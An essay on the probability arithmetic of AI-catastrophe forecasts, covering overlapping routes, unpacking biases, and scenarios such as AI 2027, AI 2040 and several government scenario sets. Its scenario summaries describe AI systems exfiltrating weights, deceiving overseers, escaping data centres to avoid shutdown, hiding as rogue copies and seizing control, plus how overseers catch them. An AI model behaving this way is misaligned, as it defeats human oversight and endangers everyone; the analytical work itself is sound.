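A forecaster who has listed several routes to an AI catastrophe still has to combine their probabilities into one. Adding them is correct only if no two routes can happen together, and even then the total is only as good as the estimates. People tend to give too little weight to routes that nobody has named, but once somebody names the routes, they often overestimate the probability of the outcome.

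### How far the routes overlap

Suppose there are five routes to humans permanently losing control to AI systems, each with a 5% chance. If at most one route can happen, the chance that one does is 25%. If the routes are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance that at least one does is 22.6%. If they always occur together, the chance is only 5%, because all five describe the same futures.

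A forecaster can avoid double-counting by assigning each catastrophic future to the first route on the list that it contains. If there are five independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the first contributes 5% to the total. The second contributes 4.75%, which is 5% of the 95% of futures where the first did not happen. All five add up to 22.6%.

Routes in AI stories can overlap heavily. In the follow-up to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gets its weights out of the company through Chinese hackers, cryptocurrency-mining farms and public websites. All three happen in the same story, so listing them as separate routes and adding their probabilities would count that future three times.

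A shared step also makes routes overlap. Suppose all five routes need a misaligned AI, which has a 20% chance of existing, and each route then has an independent 25% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5% chance overall. But adding them gives 25%, which must be wrong, because none of the routes can happen without a step that has only a 20% chance. The solution is to estimate that step once and combine only what comes after it:

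0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵) = 15.3%

The error grows with the length of the list.

| Number of routes | Adding them | Treating them as independent | Estimating the shared step once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 50% | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 100% | 64.2% | 19.9% |

Adding the probabilities of twenty routes makes catastrophe look certain, although its actual probability is still just under 20%. Going from ten routes to twenty raises the correct answer by one percentage point, whereas halving the chance of misalignment would halve every figure in the last column. If the routes share a cause but don't strictly require it, the effect is similar but weaker. Humanity's general competence affects Soares's requirements for survival in this way.

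Engineers face the same problem with safeguards. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency core-cooling systems that its designers meant to be independent. But Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that a single fire damaged all five because their control cables ran too close together. If each system had an independent 5% chance of failing, all five would fail together about once in 3.2 million cases. With a shared cause, the chance could be as high as 5%. Ignoring shared causes therefore leads people to overestimate the total risk from a list of routes to disaster, and to underestimate the risk that a set of backups will all fail.

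### Small overestimates on many routes

A total can also be much too high when the routes do exclude one another, because small overestimates add up. This error is called the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose ten such routes each deserve a probability of 2%. A forecaster who gives each one 5% will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% instead of 20%. Each estimate is only three percentage points too high, and few people would object to any of them because 2% and 5% both sound like "unlikely".

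Errors build up differently here than in the original fallacy, although the name suggests a mirror image. They compound when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of stages, but if ten routes are each rated 20% too high, their sum is also only 20% too high. For a sum to be badly wrong, the forecaster has to overrate the routes by a large factor, such as by giving 5% to a route that deserves 2%. This is easy to do with very unlikely events. Someone who feels that 0.1% would sound absurdly confident may write 1% instead, and fifty such routes would add up to 50% instead of 5%.

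People seldom write such a sum down. More often, a speaker lists a dozen ways that AI could end in disaster and says the case is disjunctive, and the audience concludes that disaster is likely. An overestimate is then hard to find because there is no number to dispute. But a disjunctive argument goes wrong only if the speaker or the audience gives some of the routes too much probability, so a critic should say which ones.

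### Branches missing from a fault tree

The opposite mistake appears in an experiment that Slovic and colleagues first published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw the full tree, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. These students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that left out three of the main branches. If the second group had allowed for the missing branches, its estimate for "other" would have equalled the first group's estimates for "other" and those three branches combined.

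| Group | Tree | Share given to "other" | Share needed to match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | Full | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | No starting system, ignition or mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | No battery, fuel system or engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | Full | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | No starting system, ignition or mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved most of the missing share to the branches they could see. For example, when the starting system, ignition and mischief were missing, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, also gave "other" far too little. They allowed for about two fifths of the missing share, compared with about a sixth for the students who saw the same tree. Expertise may have helped, but the groups of mechanics were small.

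This study could not show whether a shorter tree makes the failure itself seem less likely, because the answers had to add up to 100. In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches thought a car was less likely to fail to start, from any cause, than people who saw the full tree did. Similarly, a reader who sees three routes to an AI catastrophe may think it less likely than a reader who sees six, even if both know that their lists are incomplete.

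The experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group's answers were closer to the truth. Those who saw a short tree may also have trusted whoever drew it to include the main causes. That would be reasonable for cars, because people have a century of experience with why they fail to start, but less so for AI catastrophes, since nobody has seen enough of them to know the main causes.

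### What happens when someone names the cases

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Unpacking an event into named cases tends to raise the probability people give it, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. (The conjunction fallacy is different because it involves adding detail to one case, not dividing an event into several.)

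*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports a test with 59 doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen and were told she had only one condition. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", giving the last an average of 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

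The long list may have corrected a mistake by reminding some doctors of conditions they had overlooked. In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation here, because every doctor knows that a patient might live between one and ten years. Doctors who were considering another outcome seem to have given this one too little weight.

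With only two possibilities, the excess disappeared. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, half estimated the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay and half estimated his chance of dying during it. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So people overrate possibilities that are spelled out relative to those left vague, rather than overrating everything they estimate.

One objection is that people may take the mention of a case as a hint that it is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A phone number gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The total does not always exceed 100%, however. When other researchers asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature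 than gasoline, and others how likely the reverse was, the two averages added up to less.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found a similar effect in political experts. Scenario consultants often tell businesses that they can avoid overconfidence by constructing detailed stories about a wider range of futures. Tetlock tried this with the experts, who imagined various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. He described the results in *Expert Political Judgment*, which the economist Bryan Caplan summarised for Econlib (2006).

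Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada came to 158%. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

Tetlock called open-minded experts "foxes" and experts who rely on a favourite theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually make better forecasts, but in these exercises the foxes who specialised in the subject were the most prone to error. The hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. If the same is true of AI, people who know the field well and take many scenarios seriously may be especially likely to overestimate how probable those scenarios are.

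The 158% total is the stronger of the two findings, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%, whatever happens in Canada. The drop in accuracy depends on what happened in just two countries. If Canada had broken up, experts who raised their estimates of a break-up would have looked more accurate.

### Unpacking only one side

Support theory expresses the effect as a formula. Let s(C) be the support for catastrophe, meaning how strong the case for it seems to a person who reads a particular description of it, and let s(S) be the support for survival. Then:

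judged probability of catastrophe = s(C) ÷ (s(C) + s(S))

Suppose a reader starts with 20 units of support for catastrophe and 80 for survival. Naming ten routes to catastrophe raises the 20 to 50, the same overestimate as in the earlier example. Naming routes to survival would raise the 80 by the same factor, to 200.

| What the reader has unpacked | Support for catastrophe | Support for survival | Judged probability of catastrophe |
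|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Only catastrophe | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Only survival | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| Both | 50 | 200 | 20% |

The reader's estimate varies from 9% to 38% even though the reader has learned nothing new about AI. It tends to be higher when a writer describes ten disasters and covers survival in one sentence, and lower when a critic goes through the safeguards in detail but leaves disaster vague. Cappelen and colleagues unpacked survival into four stories, which on its own would make survival seem more likely, but they also gave a difficulty with each story, which makes it seem less likely.

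One-sided lists can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a head scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible. Of those whose description named only sinusitis, 20% said they would order the scan, compared with 32% of those whose description also named four more serious conditions.

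A list of routes to catastrophe should raise a reader's estimate of the risk only if it includes a workable route that the reader had not already accounted for.

### Corrections and their limits

Redelmeier and colleagues knew of no simple way to remove the effect, but forecasters can do several things to reduce it.

The most obvious correction is to make the probabilities of all the cases add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives ten routes to catastrophe a total of 50% but, when asked separately, still gives survival 80%. These add up to 130%, so there must be a mistake. Scaling everything down to 100% brings catastrophe to 38%, which is still nearly twice the 20% implied by the survival estimate, because the forecaster split only catastrophe into separate routes. Checking the total can also miss the mistake altogether, since a forecaster who starts with 38% for catastrophe and 62% for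 survival has figures that already add up to 100%, much as the Toronto students' estimates did.

Tversky and Koehler found that the effect was weaker for frequencies than for probabilities, so imagining 100 futures may help here, as it may with a single story. But the students who saw the car fault trees were already dividing up 100 failures, and they still neglected the missing branches.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training in avoiding common errors improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. In one course written for such a tournament, researchers encouraged people to imagine more futures, as Tetlock's exercises had, but also warned them not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. It is unclear how much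 this rule contributes to better forecasts.

Redelmeier and colleagues also recommended unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities that are about equally specific. For AI, this means dividing survival as finely as catastrophe, which is hard. Suppose ten routes to catastrophe should get 2% each and two routes to survival should get 40% each. A forecaster who gives each of the small routes 5% makes their total two and a half times too high. The forecaster is unlikely to overrate the large routes that much, since each would then have a 100% chance. If the forecaster gives them 50% each, catastrophe comes to 33% after all the estimates are scaled to add up to 100%. Dividing survival just as finely would take forty routes of 2% each. Few people would have the patience to write them, and many of the routes would be hard to tell apart because they consist mostly of nothing going badly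 wrong.

Forecasters can also include a category for other routes, so that they do not treat a list as complete. But every version of the car tree had such a category, and people gave it too little probability. Past surprises are one guide to how large it should be. Slovic and colleagues describe several failures that experts did not foresee. In one, the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. A list of survival stories needs a category for other routes too, because Dung found a story that did not fit easily among the original four.

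Finally, a forecaster can compare the total with a direct estimate of the outcome, preferably one written down before seeing the list. Suppose a forecaster's direct estimate is 14%, but ten mutually exclusive routes at 5% each add up to 50%. If the forecaster had already considered seven of the routes when making the direct estimate, only the three new ones are a reason to raise it. Adding 5% for each of those gives 29%. If the correct probability is 2% per route, or 20% in total, 29% is still too high but much closer than 50%. However, this method works only if the forecaster gave the seven familiar routes enough weight in the direct estimate, and the Tel Aviv doctors gave too little weight even to outcomes they knew well.

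For some technologies, people can check an estimate of risk against a record of past failures. Slovic and colleagues wrote that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled. If an engineer's list of possible faults gave a new dam a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the engineer would have good reason to think that the list was incomplete or the estimates too low. No such record exists for AIs that could take control from humanity. A direct estimate of that risk is also a matter of judgement, and it may agree with the total from a list only because the same person made both.

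## Branching endings: what a second ending adds to a scenario

A story that ends in catastrophe spells out only one outcome, and people tend to overrate outcomes that are spelled out for them. Adding an ending in which things go well should reduce this effect. *AI 2027* has such an ending, and Lifland told AXRP that the team included it because they worried a single ending would make them look more confident of disaster than they were.

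However, the two endings share everything before October 2027, so the second is of little use to a reader who doubts that events will get that far.

### How the team wrote the endings

The project began in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with a first draft written mostly by Lifland. Starting from the present, the team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and continued until they reached an ending. According to the foreword to the printable version of *AI 2027*, they then scrapped the draft and started again, and did this many times.

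AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies and AIs and try to act as each realistically would. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts on AI policy and AI technology.

The team said they had not aimed for any particular ending. They finished the race ending first. They also wanted to show a more hopeful result from roughly the same premises, so they then wrote the slowdown ending, which took several attempts.

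The two endings are therefore different kinds of evidence. The race ending is some evidence of where events tend to lead because the team did not fix it in advance, although people who were already worried about AI made all the choices. The team chose the outcome of the slowdown ending first and then looked for the most likely way to reach it, so that ending is closer to an existence proof that humans could keep control after such a bad start.

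### One vote

The endings divide when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do about Agent-4. The company's researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and someone has leaked their memo to the *New York Times*. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese rival is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 builds the successor that wins over the government. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two members changing their minds would switch the ending.

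After the vote to slow down, the company cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, which makes it harder for them to keep their lies consistent. Outside experts question isolated copies about their research and catch them contradicting one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in English that people can read, so it cannot plot unnoticed. It speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To make up for the lost speed, the president hands the company most of its American rivals' computing power. Researchers use Safer-1 to find a training method that works, and its successors reach superintelligence in April 2028. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, and it cooperates with the American AI in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

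Humans keep control of the AIs in the slowdown ending, but only through a committee of ten to twenty people. *AI 2027* describes how this committee might give up its power and how it might keep it forever, and calls both futures plausible, so the ending contains another branch point that the team left open. Neither future counts as humans losing control to AI systems, but someone who fears dictatorship would regard the second as a catastrophe.

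### What a branch does to the probabilities

In a purely illustrative example, the shared opening has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, there is a 70% chance that the race follows and a 30% chance that the slowdown does.

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| The shared opening, then the race ending | 7% |
| The shared opening, then the slowdown ending | 3% |
| Anything else | 90% |

An opening with a 10% chance would have to be as broad as "a leading company finds signs that its best AI is working against it while a rival is close behind." The published opening, with all its dates and details, is far less likely. The endings have to be equally broad, with AIs taking control in one and humans keeping control in the other.

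The slowdown ending describes another 3% of futures without making the opening any more likely, and 90% of futures remain undescribed. On these numbers, the race ending alone would leave the chance that humans permanently lose control to AI systems anywhere between 7% and 100%. Adding the slowdown ending lowers the upper limit to 97%.

The 70% applies only to futures that begin with the shared opening, though a reader might also mistake it for the overall chance of catastrophe. If the opening has a 10% chance of happening and humans lose control in 20% of all other futures, the overall chance is 25% (7% plus 18%). It reaches 70% only if humans lose control in 70% of the other futures too.

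The team thought the race ending more likely, but when Lifland discussed the endings on AXRP, he gave no probability for either. Without a figure, readers may assume the odds are even, especially since the website invites them to choose an ending. To compare the endings, readers also have to accept the opening for the sake of argument, and they can easily forget afterwards that it was in doubt.

### How much depends on the vote

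A pair of endings can work like an experiment in which only one thing changes. Here the vote changes, which draws attention to whether people would stop using an extremely useful AI because of evidence that fell short of proof. With a single ending, that decision might have received little attention. Lifland said the team wanted to show which decisions separated success from failure, and that writing both endings had helped them see this for themselves.

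In the slowdown ending, though, the vote changes and researchers also take only about three months to solve a problem they had been unable to solve before. The company could have slowed down and still failed. When it builds its superintelligence, its researchers are unsure whether the AI is aligned, and they know that if it is not, they will find out too late.

The company could also have raced and been lucky, since the committee does not know whether the warning signs are a false alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said in a July 2026 podcast interview (80,000 Hours' *#253*) that humans in the tabletop exercises sometimes race ahead and survive because the person playing the AIs has decided that the AIs are aligned after all.

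So there are at least four combinations. The table keeps the earlier numbers and adds two more invented ones, an 80% chance that AIs take control if the company races and a 50% chance if it slows down.

| | AIs take control | Humans keep control |
|---|---|---|
| The company races | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| The company slows down | 1.5% | 1.5% |

*AI 2027* tells the stories in the top left and bottom right. On these numbers, slowing down lowers the chance of a takeover from 80% to 50%, but a reader who knows only those two stories might conclude that it removes the danger.

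### The most likely year and the middle year

Harms, writing for MIRI, had two main criticisms of the scenario, and the first was about its date. The most likely year for an event (the *mode*) can be much earlier than the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened (the *median*). For instance, superintelligence might have an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is then 2027, but there is an 82% chance that superintelligence arrives later, and the median is 2030. Harms noted that forecasts of human-level AI on two prediction sites, Metaculus and Manifold, had this shape, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

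They have this shape because delays can be much longer than speed-ups. A hardware breakthrough could save only part of the two or three years the scenario allows, whereas the wars and strange laws Harms expected could add many more. Harms compared writers who keep choosing the most plausible next step to people who plan building work expecting every stage to go smoothly.

Lifland described the same problem on AXRP. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the likelier option every month will never include it, even though there is a 52% chance that it happens at least once in two years. The team tried to avoid this, though Lifland thought they should probably have included more strange events. He added that critics would then have objected to whichever events the team chose.

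Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, explained that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that events had a one in five chance of moving at least that fast.

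Many readers still took 2027 as the team's central forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Harms had predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and had wished for a more visible warning. Lifland and Kokotajlo later measured slower progress, which fits Harms's prediction.

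AI 2027 has two endings, but the second does not show how uncertain the team was about timing. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. The team's uncertainty was much wider than that four-month gap, since they thought the AI progress they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

### Is the hopeful ending realistic?

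Harms also objected that only the race ending is realistic, and that the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Harms saw value in such an exercise in hope, provided readers know it is one.

Some of these objections concern Agent-4, which Harms expected to have read *AI 2027*, to know that a committee might shut it down, and to escape from its data centre as a precaution. Harms also doubted that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously, because they are used to managing humans and would probably think the AI just needed better supervision. If either country went back to a weaker model, Harms expected the other to overtake it.

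A writer could meet the first objection by changing the plot so that the company secures its data centres better or catches the AI as it leaves. The doubts about leaders and competition are more serious, because they apply to most stories in which governments or companies choose to slow down.

The team agreed with much of this. They said the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they did not endorse many of the choices in it. They described it as their best guess at how humanity could muddle through, with the help of luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles. Lifland said all the authors would agree that the people in this ending could not be very confident of success. The race ending is therefore what the team expected after such an opening, while the slowdown ending is what they expected if humans stay in control.

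### The ending they abandoned

The team had also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in a few months, and one member later outlined it online. In it, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after finding clear evidence of misalignment. Their governments sign a treaty to pause the development of AI smarter than humans, and enforce it by monitoring computing power. Researchers then work on alignment for as long as it takes, which might be one year or more than twenty. Finally, they align an AI with the interests of humanity as a whole, through a process in which a large share of people can vote.

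They gave up because they could not make it feel realistic. Lifland told AXRP that the geopolitical assumptions were the hard part, and that this difficulty was worth knowing about. The difficulty is some evidence that humanity would struggle to get a long pause, but big political changes often sound unrealistic until they happen. One reader gave the break-up of the Soviet Union as an example. Few people would have believed a forecast that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave.

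The difficulty also depends on where the branch begins. By October 2027, the company in the scenario has a two-month lead and relies on a misaligned AI for much of its work, including cybersecurity. If the story branched a year or two earlier, people would have more time and more ways to succeed.

### Changing the opening

The team invited readers to write their own branches, starting wherever they thought the scenario first went wrong, and planned to give thousands in prizes for the best ones. They also asked AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to sketch what they thought success would look like, even if only in ten pages. Such branches could cover some of the 90% of futures that both endings leave out. But Lifland said in 2026 that the alternative scenarios people submitted were less exciting than he had hoped.

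Some later stories change the premises. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind. Harms thought this was very wrong because the top companies were close together and researchers carry ideas between them. In a comment on the MIRI essay, a member of the *AI 2027* team replied that the race had turned out closer than expected, but that a single leader with a few months' advantage was still a reasonable guess. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts from a closer race, with two rivals each one month behind the leader. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* instead puts the takeoff five years later.

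Changing a premise can also change how much the branch point matters. A company whose nearest American rival is six months behind can slow down for three months and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if two rivals were only one month behind. The vote that determines the outcome of the original story would then matter much less, unless the other companies slowed down as well.

### A recommended path

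In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario describing what the team thinks should happen. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

The main branch point comes after the 2028 American election, before AIs have automated AI research. The new president has five options, which Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours.

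| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as it can |
| C | Gives up a few months of its lead for safety, but still races China |
| B | Does the same, and also sabotages Chinese AI projects |
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down, which each side can verify |
| S | Shuts the development of advanced AI down |

The team also wrote short scenarios for the racing plans. In those, negotiations with China fail because the United States will not let China verify US compliance with the deal. Comparing these stories with the main one draws attention to verification, a more specific lesson than "slow down". The five plans are only a selection, and Kokotajlo said there were too many other possible deals to fit into one flowchart.

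Under Plan A, countries ban the rapid self-improvement that drives the plot of *AI 2027*. Companies publish how they train their models, and the plan lets several companies in different countries catch up with the leader. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since signing it. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. By 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a public dividend supports the rest.

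The team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if that happens, a risk compared in the interview to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

| Future | If Plan A has a 5% chance | If Plan A has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, without a catastrophe | 4.25% | 17% |
| Plan A, followed by a catastrophe | 0.75% | 3% |
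| No Plan A | 95% | 80% |

The main story belongs in the first row. The team mostly expects the outcomes in the last row, yet the longest and most detailed narrative is about Plan A. The exact plot must be much less likely than 5–20%, because that range covers any similar story. Kokotajlo thinks any major deal with China is unlikely, and that companies publishing all their research is probably the least likely part of the story. He now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China.

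A story with a happy ending also cannot convey a 15% chance of failure, because the reader only sees the plan succeed. To get a sense of the risk, the reader would have to imagine about six versions of the story, with one ending in disaster.

None of this counts against Plan A as a recommendation. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. If that chance were 60%, an invented figure, adopting Plan A would cut it by three quarters, to 15%, however unlikely governments were to adopt the plan. The overall risk would be about 58% if the chance of adoption were 5%, and 51% if it were 20%. Reading about the plan should therefore do little to reassure someone trying to predict what will happen, though it may matter a great deal to someone who can influence governments.

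### A hundred games

Harms was curious how often the team's tabletop exercises ended in each way, and encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a rough account of the roughly 100 games the team had run by July 2026, most of which started a few months before AIs automate AI research. In these games, countries and companies usually race, and the AIs become able to take over easily if they are misaligned. Whether they do take over depends largely on whether the person playing them has decided that they are misaligned. The number of takeovers therefore partly reflects the players' opinions about alignment, which is the issue in dispute.

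The games are better at producing endings that nobody planned. Three or four of them finished in the same odd position. Most of the world had shut down its data centres and begun rebuilding AI slowly, the United States or China was running a small secret project, and a rogue AI was hiding on scattered laptops from the people hunting it. Fear of the rogue AI had led countries to cooperate. The AI was smarter than anyone else but had hardly any computing power. The players ran out of time before they found out who would win.

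About ten games began with the United States and China already willing to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but roughly two still ended in an AI takeover. In one of those two, governments restricted computing power without requiring companies to publish their research, and made little progress on alignment before a new administration lifted the limits. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

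Two takeovers in ten games give little support to Kokotajlo's 15%. Even if the games were a fair sample of possible futures, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 55%.

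## Scenario ensembles: covering more futures without assigning probabilities

A branching story such as *AI 2027* explores what could follow from one opening, while a *scenario ensemble* also varies the opening. Its writers pick several uncertain factors, such as how fast AI will improve and whether countries will cooperate, and write scenarios for different combinations of them. The best-known ensembles about AI give no probabilities, and readers cannot work out the probability of a bad outcome by counting how many scenarios end badly.

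### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote one of the most detailed ensembles, *The future of AI* (2025), for policymakers. The team used *morphological analysis*, which involves listing the possible states of each uncertain factor and then considering how those states could combine.

They began with 25 parameters and kept nine, trying to choose ones that did not simply cause or follow from the others. For example, they dropped job losses because these depend largely on how well AI can work alone. Four of the nine matter most to whether humans keep control:

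- whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold
- whether anyone knows how to keep AI aligned once humans can no longer check its work (*scalable alignment*)
- whether the United States and China have both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage
- whether at least 20 countries and regions, including those two and the EU, have a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI

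The other five concern economically useful AI agents, guardrails against misuse, powerful *open-weight* models (which anyone can download and modify), whether America's lead over China is under a year, and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else.

The team treated each of the nine parameters as a yes-or-no question, which gave 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations. They removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten narratives. After comments from 20 outside experts, they arrived at five scenarios with two endings each.

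| Scenario | Main story | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and is useful mainly for narrow tasks | Cheap AI spreads slowly and helps people | Criminals use open-weight models in a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate the market for AI agents | European and open models provide some competition | The companies suspend services in Europe in a fight over regulation |
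| Diplomacy | An AI copies itself and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating | A treaty licenses advanced AI | Rivalry wears away a partial pause |
| Arms race | The United States and China build AI in secret state projects | They go to war over Taiwan | A nuclear standoff leads to an uneasy truce |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | AI brings abundance and runs much of the world | Misaligned AIs seize control for good |

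Each ending is a long narrative with invented companies and dated events, so, like any detailed story, it is unlikely to come true in full. It is useful as an example of a much broader class of futures.

### What the filter removed

The Centre for Future Generations explained four of the rules it used to remove combinations. One excluded an arms race without automated AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a top security priority until it was speeding up its own development. Another excluded a clear front-runner alongside a narrow American lead over China, unless countries had an agreement to coordinate development. This second rule seems to remove too much, because both conditions, taken literally, would also hold if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else.

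The other two rules had more to do with relevance. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. These futures share the same answers to two of the nine questions, so they make up a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512. They could hold much more or much less than a quarter of the probability, because the combinations are not equally likely.

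The team also listed futures with neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment, since misaligned AI would be less dangerous there. But that combination described the world when they were writing. Plateau seems to fit that description too, so they cannot have applied the rule strictly.

Such a filter could mislead someone who reads the set as a forecast. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 40% chance that somebody releases powerful open-weight models, and large-scale misuse follows in a quarter of those futures. The chance of release with misuse is then 10%, and the chance of release without it is 30%. An ensemble that omits the second case will show misuse every time these models are released, although it would follow only a quarter of the time.

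### Why counting endings does not work

Only one of the ten endings clearly leaves humans permanently without control. In the other ending of Take-off, AIs run most organisations and no longer act solely in human interest, so some readers would count that ending too. Others would add the war over Taiwan. The share of bad endings could therefore be 10%, 20% or 30%, and none of these figures is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

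The number of endings also depended on editorial decisions. The team first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Experts suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. War was now one of two results of that scenario rather than the only one, but nobody had shown that it was half as likely as before. Similarly, cutting Plateau would raise the share of endings with a clear loss of control from one in ten to one in eight, and instead adding two more versions of the AI takeover would raise it to three in twelve.

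Even selecting uniformly from the 512 combinations would not solve this problem. Among futures in which AI automates research, it would give those in which countries sign a strict treaty the same weight as those in which they do not. Someone would still have to estimate how likely the treaty is.

### Government scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios the office first wrote in 2023. The original set used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The office cut these to 13 by removing incoherent or implausible ones, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

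The new version has six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, job losses, and global cooperation. Each has a five-point scale, so a full grid would contain 15,625 combinations. The office published five scenarios. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and speeds up dramatically in Take-Off. In Take-Off, the leading AI has hidden goals and considerable control over critical systems by 2030. The office added Augmented Growth in this version to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is a sensible reason to include a hopeful scenario, but not evidence that it is likely.

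The scenarios also assume that the British government does not intervene, so that officials can use them to test interventions. Even if the office had given probabilities, they would have applied only to a world without new British policies.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote a simpler set of scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In the four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has two variants; examples include AI that works only in digital settings and superintelligence. The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but not what happens to people as a result, so even the superintelligence variant could end well or badly.

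| Ensemble | What varies | Scenarios | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no parameters | Five, with ten endings | None |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties, scored from 1 to 5 | Five | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | The pace of AI progress | Four, with eight variants | None, but reports what experts expected |

The first scenario in the OECD set, in which AI stays at roughly the level it had reached by October 2025, is already out of date because AI has improved a great deal since then. Progress could still stall at a higher level.

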